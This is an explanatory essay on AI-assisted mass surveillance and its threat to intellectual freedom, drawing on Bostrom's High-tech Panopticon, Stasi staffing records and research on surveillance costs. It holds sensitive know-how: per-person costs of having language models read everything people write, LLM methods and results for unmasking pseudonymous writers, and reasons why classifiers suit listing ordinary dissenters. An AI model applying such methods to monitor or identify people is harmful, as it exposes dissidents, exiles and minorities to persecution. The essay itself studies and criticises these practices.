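# Universal surveillance with AI-assisted human overseers and the risk to intellectual freedom

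## What universal surveillance with AI-assisted overseers means

Universal surveillance is continuous monitoring of a whole population, whether or not the authorities suspect the people being monitored. In its AI-assisted form, software reads or watches everything and passes a small part of it to human overseers, who review it and decide what to do. The worry for intellectual freedom is that a system able to find a bomb-maker can also find a dissident. People who know the system is running may also stop reading, saying or joining things that are lawful.

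### Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes such a system. He called it the High-tech Panopticon, after an eighteenth-century prison design. Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device hung round the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Bostrom explains in a note that he chose the tag's Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of uses for such a system.

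The tag encrypts sound and pictures and uploads them continuously. Software classifies what the wearer is doing in real time, using hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When it detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to one of several "patriot monitoring stations", vast office complexes staffed around the clock. A "freedom officer" there watches on several screens and listens through headphones.

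The officer can start by asking the wearer, over an audio link, for an explanation or a better view. He can also send an inspector, a drone or a rapid response unit. Arrest or some other penalty follows only in the small fraction of cases where the wearer carries on after repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which Bostrom takes to include most indoor spaces and vehicles. The authorities can see directly what a person types and what appears on the screen, so encryption doesn't hide a search query or a half-written letter from them.

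Bostrom gave the system some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. Human supervisors and other software closely monitor the officers to prevent abuse. In a note, he sketched a variant in which 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymised feed, and the authorities receive the identifiable version only if at least ten of them vote that it warrants a further look.

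These protections limit who sees a feed and how much of it they see, but they don't determine what counts as suspicious. The vignette leaves that open, so whoever writes the list of what to flag decides whether it includes pamphlets as well as pathogens. Bostrom's argument supports only a short list of acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, but the cameras and software would work just as well with a longer list.

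He described the system to work out what it would take to stop individuals from using some future cheap and easy means of mass destruction. He gave no overall verdict on whether to build it. Among other dangers, he noted that it could protect despots from rebellion and prevent people with unpopular beliefs from taking refuge in anonymity.

### Possibly watched and always watched

The original panopticon was a building that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described in *Panopticon*, a series of letters he wrote in 1787. Its cells were arranged around the edge of a circle, with the inspector's lodge at the centre. Windows in the outer wall lit each cell from behind, while blinds and partitions in the lodge kept prisoners from seeing whether anyone was inside. A building 100 feet across with two storeys of cells would hold 96 people. Ideally, Bentham thought, the inspector would watch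 every inmate at every instant. Since he considered that impossible, the next best thing was for inmates always to have reason to believe they were being watched and be unable to check.

The French philosopher Michel Foucault (1995) turned this prison plan into a general account of power in *Discipline & Punish*, first published in French in 1975. He described this kind of power as "visible and unverifiable" because the inmate always sees the tower but never knows whether anyone in it is looking at him. The surveillance has permanent effects even if the inspector looks only now and then, because the inmate restrains himself. It also matters little who sits in the tower, or why, since a malicious child would have the same effect on the inmates as a conscientious warder.

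Foucault focused almost entirely on inmates' belief that they might be watched, but Bentham thought actual inspection mattered too. He expected inmates to try a slight transgression, then a larger one if the first succeeded, and so learn to tell a loose inspection from a strict one. He therefore wanted each man to be under real inspection for as much of the time as possible, reasoning that the greater the chance that someone was looking, the more strongly the man would feel watched.

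Software processes every moment of a freedom tag wearer's life, so the wearer cannot hope to go unobserved. A person may be watching too. The wearer cannot predict whether the software will flag a particular remark or gesture, or how an officer will interpret it.

Constant watching also has effects that the mere possibility of being watched does not. If Bentham's inspector missed a prisoner's misconduct, the prisoner got away with it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023) points out in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* that stored data allows surveillance backward in time, even if the watcher did not know whom to look for when the data was collected. Such a system can therefore harm people who never knew about it and never changed their behaviour, whereas Bentham's blinds worked only on people who could see the inspector's lodge.

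The two designs also differ in how the guards are overseen. In Bentham's prison, the head keeper could watch his subordinates as easily as the inmates, and any member of the public could visit as part of "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world". A monitoring station that receives images from people's bedrooms could not reasonably admit the public. Bostrom's design instead uses other software and other staff to oversee the officers, and its closest equivalent to Bentham's public visits is a panel of 100 citizens.

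### From data to behaviour

Leaving aside the necklaces and the office complexes, the system is a simple chain. It collects data about people, and software raises a flag, which signals that someone should review a person, a message or a scene. An overseer then decides what to do, and the consequence can range from a question over an audio link to a prison sentence. People who know about the system change what they do, including the great majority whom no overseer will ever look at.

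The Moscow metro has a small version of universal surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries, using investigative reporting, audits, procurement notices and other public documents. One of them is Sfera, which lets metro riders pay by face recognition and draws on passport and other administrative databases. The Russian authorities introduced it as a modernisation of ticketing. By 2022, according to reports the paper cites, police had used Sfera to identify and in effect detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. Many people who had protested before also reported arrests ahead of large public holidays, before any new protest had taken place.

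The last link, the change in behaviour, is the hardest to observe, because a protest that nobody dares to organise leaves no arrest record. A good overseer also has the least effect on this link, because although he may dismiss every mistaken flag, people outside the monitoring station cannot see how careful he is.

Some terms for what is at stake need fixed meanings:

- **Intellectual freedom** is the freedom to read, think, discuss and publish without fear of punishment.
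- **Intellectual privacy**, the legal scholar Neil Richards's term, is protection from being watched while reading, thinking and talking ideas over. It concerns the stage before anyone has published anything.
- **Dissent** is expressed or organised opposition to those in power or to prevailing opinion. The second half of the definition matters, since a hostile majority can punish people as well as a government can.
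- A **chilling effect** occurs when people give up lawful speech, reading or association because they fear the consequences. A burglar who stays at home because of a camera is not an instance of it; a student who leaves a book on the shelf because the library keeps a log is.

Bostrom predicted this kind of effect for his own system. He wrote that people who believe everything they say is on the record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional" and avoid anything that could draw an outrage mob or leave a permanent mark on their résumé.

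### Flags and their errors

Much of the new capacity to raise flags comes from large language models. Developers train these programs on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to follow instructions. The models can summarise a message or transcript, sort it by topic or answer questions about it in ordinary language.

Schneier explains why this matters by distinguishing surveillance from spying. A detective conducting surveillance reports where a person went, whom he met and what he bought, while a detective who spies on him reports what he said. Computers long ago made the first kind of report easy to produce. Reporting what people said required somebody to listen and understand, and the keyword filters that censors used instead were coarse and easy to evade. With a language model, the operator can ask questions about the conversations directly. Schneier's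 examples include asking who has talked about a particular topic in the past month and who is planning to attend a political protest.

The answers will contain mistakes, and how many depends heavily on how rare the people being sought are. Suppose ten residents of a town of 10,000 are plotting an attack. The base rate, the share of the population that belongs to the group being sought, is 0.1 per cent. If the software flags nine of the ten plotters, its recall, the share of the group that it finds, is 90 per cent. Suppose it also flags 1 per cent of everyone else (its false positive rate), which adds about 100 innocent residents. The officers then have about 109 people to investigate, of whom nine are plotters, so the precision, the share of flagged people who belong to the group, is about 8 per cent.

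If the software instead looks for the mayor's 2,000 opponents, with the same recall and false positive rate, it finds 1,800 of them and wrongly flags 80 other people, so its precision rises to about 96 per cent. Real error rates would differ between the two tasks, but for the same error rates, precision is higher when the target is more common. A tool that works poorly for catching rare plotters may therefore work very well for listing people who hold an ordinary minority opinion.

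A frightened society might accept low precision. Bostrom imagines a world in which a few cities have already been destroyed, and thinks the public there would probably strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, a precision of about 1 per cent.

### The vignette and the systems that exist

No state has built the High-tech Panopticon. Each system in use covers only a place, a group of people or a kind of record. The six systems that Sania and her co-authors examined differ widely in purpose and severity.

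| System | Whom it covers | What it takes in | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (Xinjiang, China) | Mainly the Uyghur minority | Biometric, medical, utility, location and communications data | Detention, re-education camps |
| Sfera (Moscow) | Metro riders | Faces, linked to administrative databases | Detention, including of protesters |
| Live facial recognition vans (United Kingdom) | People who pass a police van | Faces | Identification as a suspect |
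| Flock Safety cameras (United States) | Drivers in over 6,000 cities | Number plates | Police searches of a person's movements |
| Lavender (Gaza) | Residents of Gaza | Behaviour such as frequent changes of phone or address | Selection as a military target |
| SlimmeCheck (Amsterdam) | Welfare applicants | Applications | Suspicion of fraud |

The Xinjiang platform comes closest to the vignette because it joins many kinds of data about nearly every part of a person's life, but it targets one region and mainly one people. Its sensors were also more sophisticated than its decisions, since investigators found that simple rules, not machine-learning predictions, determined whom to detain. Sania and colleagues conclude that a system does not need a highly capable model to serve authoritarian ends. SlimmeCheck least resembles the vignette. In testing, its developers found that it was more likely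 to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants, and the city dismantled it after a series of bias audits, making it the only one of the six to end that way.

These systems have only partial coverage, but in some respects they are worse than Bostrom's because they lack the protections he included. In his system, software and people closely supervise the officers. Flock Safety, the company behind the American cameras, cannot detect abuse by the people who search its data, and the reasons police enter for their searches are often too vague to audit. The Israeli military has stated that analysts verify Lavender's recommendations, but investigative reports describe analysts who spent about 20 seconds on each and checked only that the target was male.

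Separate systems can also merge. Gideon Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, writes that the federal government has empowered companies such as Palantir and Babel Street to pool Americans' personal data in massive government databases. The data include precise locations, which make it easy to track people at protests. Epstein wrote as an advocate for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, which was campaigning for a state privacy law at the time.

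Intelligence agencies disclose much less. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 investigation by the London-based campaign group Privacy International, found that agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data. The tools can likely analyse sentiment, map relationships and predict movements. The group hedged these findings because almost all of this happens in secret, which also means that any public list of partial systems is probably incomplete.

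In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, the journalist James Ball (2026) imagines American agencies matching protesters' anonymous accounts to purchased data, sending AI personas into their chat groups and loading their faces into recognition systems before the march begins. He calls this a near-future hypothetical, but argues that every component already exists and that only policy and budgets prevent it. Bostrom also thought that a society might reach near-full surveillance without ever deciding to, by accepting one convenient piece of monitoring after another until a single further "turn of the screw" would complete the system.

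## Why watching everyone was expensive and what has changed

Until recently, a government that wanted to watch its whole population needed enough people to do the watching. They had to follow suspects, steam open letters, listen in on conversations and interpret what they collected. East Germany built one of the largest secret police forces in history to do this work, and its records show the limits of relying on human watchers.

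### The Stasi's workforce

The Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, had about 2,700 full-time staff in 1950 and 91,015 on 31 October 1989, nine days before the Berlin Wall fell. The historian Jens Gieseke gives the 1989 count in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook from the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv, which keeps the Stasi's files.

The Stasi also ran informants, citizens who secretly reported on the people around them. The German federal archive's teaching notes, *Begleittexte zum Foliensatz* (2026), put their number at about 180,000 in 1989, down from a peak of more than 200,000 between 1975 and 1977. These figures are partly extrapolations, since complete annual totals survive for only four years. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs put the 1989 figure at 189,000.

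The Stasi had one full-time employee for every 176 of East Germany's 16 million inhabitants, or one watcher for every 57 if the informants Müller-Enbergs counted are included. At that second ratio, a country of 300 million people would need more than five million watchers. *The Stasi*, a history based on the ministry's archives, puts the ratio among adults alone at about one in fifty in any year of the 1970s and 1980s.

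Most of these people were not watching anyone closely. Gieseke found that only about 51 per cent of the full-time staff had operational duties, even on a broad definition that includes managers and radio technicians. The guard service alone made up 22 per cent. The Bundesarchiv estimates that about a third of staff had no operational duties, so it evidently uses a different definition. Only about 3 per cent of the informants worked directly on people the Stasi suspected of hostile activity. Most of the others monitored a workplace or some other part of society.

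Informants also took up officers' time. An officer had to pick a candidate, secretly investigate his family and career, and usually meet him two or three times before telling him who the officer worked for. After that, the two met every few weeks for the informant to hand over reports and receive new tasks.

Reading the post was just as laborious. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online document collection, postal inspectors checked letters against large boards of wanted names and addresses. Couriers took letters to Stasi offices, where staff steamed them open, copied and resealed them. The inspectors also kept an alphabetical card index of who wrote to whom and filled the gaps from the police register of residents. A telephone company's billing system now produces much the same record, of who calls whom, as a by-product.

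The Stasi's leaders never decided that they had enough people. Full-time staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982, a period of détente in which East Germany was winning international recognition. Gieseke found no direct link between hiring and actual threats to the regime. Only shortages of people and money seem to have held the ministry back, and only to a limited extent. In January 1983 the minister, Erich Mielke, ordered a freeze on staff numbers, citing the strained economy, the small generation reaching working age and cuts to the budget that paid for offices and housing. Growth slowed from about 4 per cent a year to under 2 per cent, but it did not stop until 1987.

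In 2013 the whistleblower Edward Snowden revealed how much data the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting. Wolfgang Schmidt, a former Stasi lieutenant colonel, commented that "for us, this would have been a dream come true". Spiekermann (2014), in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*, quotes the remark but considers it historically inaccurate to picture the NSA as a technically superior Stasi. Roland Jahn, who then headed the Stasi files agency, said that the Stasi existed to keep one party in power, while Western services at least claim to protect their citizens' freedom. Schmidt's remark is therefore good evidence that the NSA could collect more than the Stasi could, but it doesn't show that the two agencies had the same purpose.

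### The price of following one person

American police faced the same shortage of labour on a smaller scale. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated what it would cost federal agents to track one suspect by various methods. They put the average FBI agent's salary, benefits and overtime at about $50 an hour. Following a car covertly takes five agents in five cars, one for each direction the suspect might take and one to move ahead of the group, so it costs $275 an hour, including fuel.

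| Method | Agents on duty throughout | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | 5 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | 2 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | None | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | None | $0.04 | $30 |

The cost of tracking a suspect falls most when agents no longer have to follow him. With a radio beeper, two agents can do the work of five, but they must still drive behind the suspect for a month. A GPS device takes about four hours of agents' time to fit and remove, plus a subscription of $40 a month. Tracking him through a phone company requires no agents in the field.

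In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. All nine justices of the US Supreme Court held that the police had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the state. Justice Samuel Alito observed that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

Bankston and Soltani developed that observation with an idea from the legal scholar Harry Surden, who argued that a high cost can work like a legal right. If the police can't afford to follow people without a strong reason, people are safe from casual tracking even where no law forbids it. When a new device removes the cost, people lose that protection without any change in the law. Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts restore it with the rule of thumb that a technique violates a reasonable expectation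 of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper.

They admitted that the figure of ten was somewhat arbitrary. Another weakness of the rule is that it compares each technique only with the generation before it. Two successive techniques that each cut the cost fivefold would both pass, even though together they would make surveillance 25 times cheaper. But their argument that high costs had protected privacy doesn't depend on the rule. It applies more strongly to whole populations than to single suspects, because the cost of tracking each person approaches zero as the number of targets grows.

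Their calculations left out the cost of equipment and of reviewing the data. The cost of review hardly matters for one suspect, because an analyst can look over a month of car journeys in an afternoon. But review was the main difficulty in watching a whole population until language models could do much of the reading. Sania and colleagues describe the resulting fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance as dramatic, but give no figure.

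### Data that people produce anyway

The Stasi had to create most of its records, but many of the records a modern government would use already exist, because people buy, install and carry the sensors that produce them.

Phones are the most important source of surveillance data. A phone with a signal registers its position with the network several times a minute, and its owner can't turn this off without losing the signal. The network needs the information to connect calls, so the location record exists before any police officer asks for it. Apps add their own records of where the phone goes, what its owner searches for and who they contact.

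Private cameras produce another large supply of footage. *Surveillance Deputies*, a 2023 article in the *Law & Society Review*, examines how ordinary people end up doing surveillance work for the state. Buyers of a Ring video doorbell automatically join Neighbors, an app where users post clips of "suspicious" activity and see what others have posted within five miles. Householders pay for these cameras, and the article reports that the state regularly seeks access to the footage.

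Police forces also have their own surveillance networks, sometimes for free. *"Free" Surveillance Tech Still Comes At A High And Dangerous Cost* (Lipton, 2026), from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes how vendors, federal agencies and rich donors give local police number-plate readers, drones and face recognition. Gifts need no budget vote, so police can acquire this equipment without a debate in the local council. Lipton adds that the data can flow on to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warns that officers can use plate-reader databases to see the travel histories of drivers across the country in real time.

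Until recently, most recorded video went unwatched, but AI can now review it. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, a law review article, discusses police "real-time crime centers" in which software analyses the camera feeds.

People publish their opinions, friendships and photographs on social media under their own names or traceable ones. Anyone can read a public post, but until recently no agency could read them all. According to press reports cited by Privacy International, the US government began using AI in early 2025 to review foreign students' social media accounts, in a programme called "Catch and Revoke", a reference to revoking their visas.

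### Data that governments buy

Advertising is the least visible source. Apps often offer advertising space in automated auctions that last a fraction of a second. Each offer goes to many possible bidders and can include the phone's advertising identifier, its location and the name of the app. Losing bidders also receive this data, so a company can join the auctions just to collect it. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the data broker Mobilewalla of doing this. Other brokers pay app makers to include code that sends the phone's location directly to the brokers.

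Brokers combine such records with property registers, shopping histories and other files, then sell them to advertisers, insurers, landlords and governments. Some sell the raw data, while others sell subscriptions to a search tool that lets an officer draw a shape on a map and see which phones were inside it and where they went next. Babel Street, one of the firms that Epstein named, has sold such a tool, called Locate X.

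American agencies have acknowledged several such purchases. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it bought phone location data and did not believe it needed a warrant. It said its analysts had searched the U.S. portion of the data five times in two and a half years. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet traffic. Those records show which computers connected to each other and when, but not what they sent.

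The *commercial data loophole* lets a government buy personal data that it would need a warrant to demand. In a report declassified in 2023, an advisory panel to the Director of National Intelligence observed that no government could have compelled billions of people to carry tracking devices at all times or to keep complete records of their reading. The panel noted that phones and apps had led people to do both without compulsion.

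Five searches in two and a half years suggest that analysts were still using the data sparingly, one investigation at a time. This may have been partly because of the labour each search required. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel (2026) considers what happens when that labour disappears, and warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could use against Americans.

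### What machine reading would cost

A rough calculation shows how far the price has fallen. Language models process text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word, and developers charge by the million tokens. Suppose a person speaks and writes about 20,000 words a day. That is about 27,000 tokens a day, or roughly 10 million a year. If everyone is under surveillance, each person's total needs to include only their own words, because what other people say to them is counted in those people's totals.

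Pictures take far more tokens. If a camera like the one on Bostrom's freedom tag sent the model one image every ten seconds for 16 waking hours, it would send 5,760 images a day. At 250 tokens each, that is about 526 million tokens a year.

OpenAI and Google each offered a small model in 2025 for $0.10 per million tokens of input. At that price:

- reading everything a person says and writes costs about **$1 a year**;
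- looking at an image every ten seconds costs about **$53 a year**.

For a country the size of East Germany, the words alone would cost about $16 million a year, enough to pay for roughly 120 FBI agents at Bankston and Soltani's rates. Adding the pictures would raise the cost to about $860 million. Employing 91,015 people at the same FBI rate would cost almost $12 billion.

Reading people's words would remain affordable at much higher model prices than processing pictures would. A model that charged thirty times as much could still read a person's words for $30 a year, but the pictures would cost nearly $1,600. Even at the low price, sending an image every second instead of every ten seconds would multiply the picture bill by ten. An operator could save money by skipping near-identical images, such as those of someone sitting at a desk. It could also use the cheap model to filter the material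 first and pass only 1 per cent to a better one. At $5 per million tokens, the second reading would add about $27 per person a year.

### Bostrom's $140

Bostrom wrote that if the price of his High-tech Panopticon fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could be continuously monitored for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He did not estimate what the system would actually cost. The $54 for words and pictures is well under $140, but the $140 has to cover the entire system.

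His figure of less than 1 per cent of world GDP is correct only at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. On that measure, output per person was about $18,000 in 2019, when he published the paper, so a cost of $140 per person was about 0.8 per cent. At market exchange rates, output per person was roughly $11,400, and the system would have taken about 1.2 per cent.

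The claim has since become true on both measures, though only just. The International Monetary Fund estimated in October 2025 that world output for that year would be about $117 trillion at market exchange rates. That is about $14,300 for each of some 8.2 billion people, and $140 is 0.98 per cent of that. Part of the change is inflation, which has made $140 worth less than it was in 2019. The nominal measure suits chips, cameras and computing better because countries buy them at world prices, while purchasing power matters more for the wages of local officers.

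Countries also differ in how easily they could afford the system, which a world average does not show. At $140 per person, it would take 14 per cent of national income in a country that produces $1,000 per person. The expense would be minor for rich countries, and they might even recover it. Bostrom argued that at this price the system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. His argument applies only if the system works as advertised, and he did not count the losses from mistaken flags or from people giving up lawful activity.

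### Costs outside the calculation

The $54 covers only the model's input. If the model also produced a 20-token verdict on each image, at $0.40 per million output tokens, that would add about $17 a year. Storing a year of images, at 50 kilobytes each and two cents per gigabyte per month, would add about $25. A wearable camera that cost $100 and lasted three years would add $33 a year. These illustrative assumptions bring the total to about $129, which leaves $11 of Bostrom's figure for everything else.

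That $11 also has to cover sending the tags' pictures over a network, repairing and replacing the tags, and converting speech into text. Integrating separate databases can also be expensive, because one agency files people by passport number, another by address and a third by phone, and they spell some names differently. The Stasi's postal inspectors had this problem when they had to complete their card index from the police register.

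Bad data add costs that the purchase price doesn't include. A purchased location trail follows a phone, which its owner may have lent to his daughter, and a camera can misread a number plate. Processing a wrong record with a model costs as little as processing a right one, but the mistake adds expense later, whether someone has to find it or it goes unnoticed.

Staff costs are the largest uncertainty. One hour of an FBI agent's time costs about as much as a year of machine watching, so the total budget could easily depend mainly on how many flags need human review.

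A government does not need to build the complete system, though. It could monitor only words, on existing phones and networks, and avoid the tags and most of the storage. Of the forms of universal surveillance in this calculation, this is the closest to affordable, and it is aimed most directly at what people say, read and write.

### Cameras and budgets

The evidence on how much has actually been invested is weaker than the arithmetic. The best-known figure for cameras comes from the market research firm IHS Markit, which predicted in 2019 that the world would have more than a billion surveillance cameras by the end of 2021, over half of them in China. This is an industry estimate based on sales, and it does not show how many of those cameras still work, who can see their pictures or whether software analyses them. A billion unconnected shop cameras would be less dangerous to dissidents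 than a much smaller network that one agency could search.

Intelligence agencies seldom publish what they spend on AI. Privacy International found that in July 2025 the British government allocated an additional £330 million over four years to the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which invests in start-ups. The money is for "dual use" technologies, which have both civilian and security uses, and the group says only that these may include AI. At most £330 million of this allocation could therefore go to AI, and the figure is little guide to total spending. Britain's agencies also have other resources. The *Financial Times* reported in 2021 that the government had contracted with Amazon Web Services to host their data. In the United States, Privacy International reports significant funding for AI chips and data centres but gives no amount.

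The British allocation averages about £82 million a year, or roughly $110 million. At the prices assumed above, the computing needed for a small model to read everything that Britain's roughly 70 million people say and write would cost about $70 million a year. That is less than the government is adding to a single investment fund, though nothing suggests that the fund pays for such surveillance.

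## How AI links records to a person and picks out dissent

Before an overseer sees anything, the surveillance system has to link records to a named person and pick out the words or movements that count as suspicious. The first step is needed even if a government can afford to read everything, because much political argument online is pseudonymous and most people on a street camera are strangers to whoever runs it. AI has made both steps much cheaper, but there is far better evidence about how well it links records to people than about how well it picks out suspicious behavior.

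### Unmasking pseudonymous writers

*Deanonymisation* means working out the real identity behind an anonymous or pseudonymous account. Researchers have known for decades how to do it with structured data, such as tables of ratings or locations. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a set of mobile phone records. Location trails sold without names can therefore often be linked to named people, since most trails return each night to a home address.

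Ordinary prose used to be harder to link to a person because somebody had to read it, notice the clues and look them up. This could take hours, so investigators saved the method for important targets. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work.

The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so their identities were already known. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. An AI agent, a model that can run web searches and act on the results, then tried to identify each user from the summary. It named 226 people correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. When it did give a name, it was right 90 per cent of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, which would buy one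 to five minutes of an FBI employee's time at the hourly rate that Bankston and Soltani used.

In a second experiment, the researchers started with the LinkedIn profiles of 987 known people and searched for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The software summarised what each person had revealed, shortlisted similar accounts and used a stronger model to judge whether the best candidate was the same person. It also produced a confidence score, so an operator could choose how many mistakes to accept. For comparison, the researchers adapted an older statistical method that had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

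| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Shortlist of similar accounts only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Shortlist, then comparison by a language model | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99 per cent precision, the full method found about 445 of the 987 people and made four or five mistakes, while the older method found one person.

Recall fell only slowly as the number of candidate accounts grew. At 90 per cent precision, it was 68 per cent with 1,000 accounts and 55 per cent with 89,000, and the researchers roughly project 45 per cent with a million. How much a person had written mattered more, and those who wrote the most were the easiest to find. In a test on film discussion forums, the software matched 3 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

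Lermen and colleagues think a skilled investigator would have found everything the models found. The models made the work cheaper. The ones they used date from late 2025, and letting the same model reason for longer raised recall at 99 per cent precision from 36 to 45 per cent, so newer models would probably do better.

### Why real pseudonyms are harder

The researchers give several reasons to expect lower recall outside the laboratory. Someone who links a LinkedIn page to an account probably never cared much about staying anonymous, and may reveal more than a careful user even after a model has removed the obvious identifiers. The researchers describe the 338 edited profiles as much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. In other tests, they split one person's posts into two accounts, but those accounts resemble each other more than a person's official and secret accounts do.

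They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to more careful writers better than recall does. A well-calibrated program should abstain more often on text from these writers, but there is no particular reason to expect it to name the wrong person more often.

The researchers' most realistic test used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after partly redacting them. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists and named 11. The researchers judged nine of those answers correct, but they had to check by hand and could not be certain.

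Another difficulty is that many pseudonymous writers have no named counterpart in the data at all. Lermen and colleagues conjecture that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the software could still find about 9 per cent of the matchable writers at 90 per cent precision. Let π be the share of accounts that have a match, R the recall, W the share of matchable accounts that the software ties to the wrong person, and F the share of unmatchable accounts that it ties to anyone. Then:

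precision = πR ÷ (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

With π at 0.0001 and R at 0.09, precision reaches 90 per cent only if F is about one in a million or less. The researchers tested about 5,000 unmatchable accounts and found no mistakes, but a single mistake would have put F at about one in 5,000 and cut precision to about 4 per cent. The sample is far too small to show that F is as low as the conjecture requires.

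A government would have advantages that the researchers lacked. It holds tax, school and employment records, and it can order a domestic website to hand over a user's registration details, in which case it hardly needs a language model. Matching by content matters most for accounts on foreign platforms that refuse such orders, and many exiles and their readers use those platforms for that reason.

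### Faces in a database and faces in the street

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of face recognition. In its one-to-many test, software compares a photograph with a gallery of known faces and returns the most similar ones. In 2018, NIST found that the best algorithms could search a gallery of 12 million people with error rates below 0.2 per cent when the photographs were good portraits.

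The leading systems have improved since. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 per cent of the people it should have found, when set so that 0.1 per cent of searches for people outside the gallery produced a false match. In August 2026 the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had ranked first in most of the scenarios in NIST's latest test and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry. The announcement includes no absolute error rate, so it does not show how many mistakes remain.

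In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) of NIST tried the technology on himself. He put his 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with other photographs of his face, using ten algorithms. A search with a full-profile photograph returned the right portrait first, with a high score. In the successful photographs he showed from his 2023 version of the exercise, his head was turned at most 60 degrees. A few photographs were still hard to match, including one that only one algorithm, a Chinese one, matched, in fifteenth place.

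Grother concluded that face search will always succeed if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. His caveats included twins, covered faces and differences between demographic groups.

Street cameras often break these conditions. They look down at people who are moving, wearing hats or staring at their phones, and a distant face may occupy only a few dozen pixels. Accuracy on mugshots is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in a crowd. Bad pictures can cause the software to match the wrong person as well as miss the right one. Grother showed that a face of 32 by 24 pixels could receive a high similarity score against a different person, and that both kinds of error rise as the head turns. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan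 and Hanaoka, 2019) describes NIST's tests on side views, webcam images and press photographs, and NIST now runs a separate test on video of people who aren't cooperating with the camera.

False matches also become more likely as the gallery grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. A search against a watchlist of 2,000 known activists would produce a false match about 0.2 per cent of the time. A search against 12 million people would produce about 12 false matches on average, so the operator would have to set a much stricter threshold and would miss more of the people it was looking for. Spotting known activists is therefore much easier than identifying everyone at a march.

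Errors are also more common for some groups than others. With the same threshold used everywhere, one algorithm that Grother presented had about a 1 in 24,000 chance of confusing two different young men born in Poland, compared with about 1 in 1,550 for two born in Ghana.

When a picture is too poor to identify someone, police can use other records. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that advises the Australian government, reports that after China's 2022 "White Paper" protests against Covid-19 lockdowns, the authorities tracked down and visited even protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to the police. By then, Chinese police had combined face recognition with biometric databases and phone trackers, which work even when a person's face is covered.

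### From keywords to meaning

Once the records have names attached, the system has to select which ones to flag. In the oldest method, software checks every message against a list of banned keywords and blocks or flags any that match.

A keyword list flags harmless messages and misses political ones. If it contains "strike", it flags a union's call to stop work, but also many messages about bowling and baseball. It misses an invitation to a vigil that reads "Bring candles to the square on Friday, same as last year", because the message contains no political word. Adding "candles" and "square" would catch the invitation, but would also send officers many messages about birthday parties.

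A language model can use the surrounding conversation to interpret a message. The operator gives it the message, the earlier messages and an instruction, and it returns a label, a score or an explanation in plain language. If someone mentioned a dead protester an hour earlier, the model can connect the candles with the death. It can also detect much irony. A program that counts positive and negative words would score "What a triumph, only four hours without water today" as praise, while a language model can recognise it as a complaint about whoever runs the waterworks.

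Language models also make it much easier to build a new classifier. Developers used to collect thousands of messages, pay people to label them and train a program on the results. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) describes research showing that GPT-3, a model from 2020, needed only a few examples to produce classifiers accurate enough for many practical tasks. A later survey of the risks of language models noted that governments could use this ability at scale for "identifying political dissent". Current models can often classify messages from a written instruction alone.

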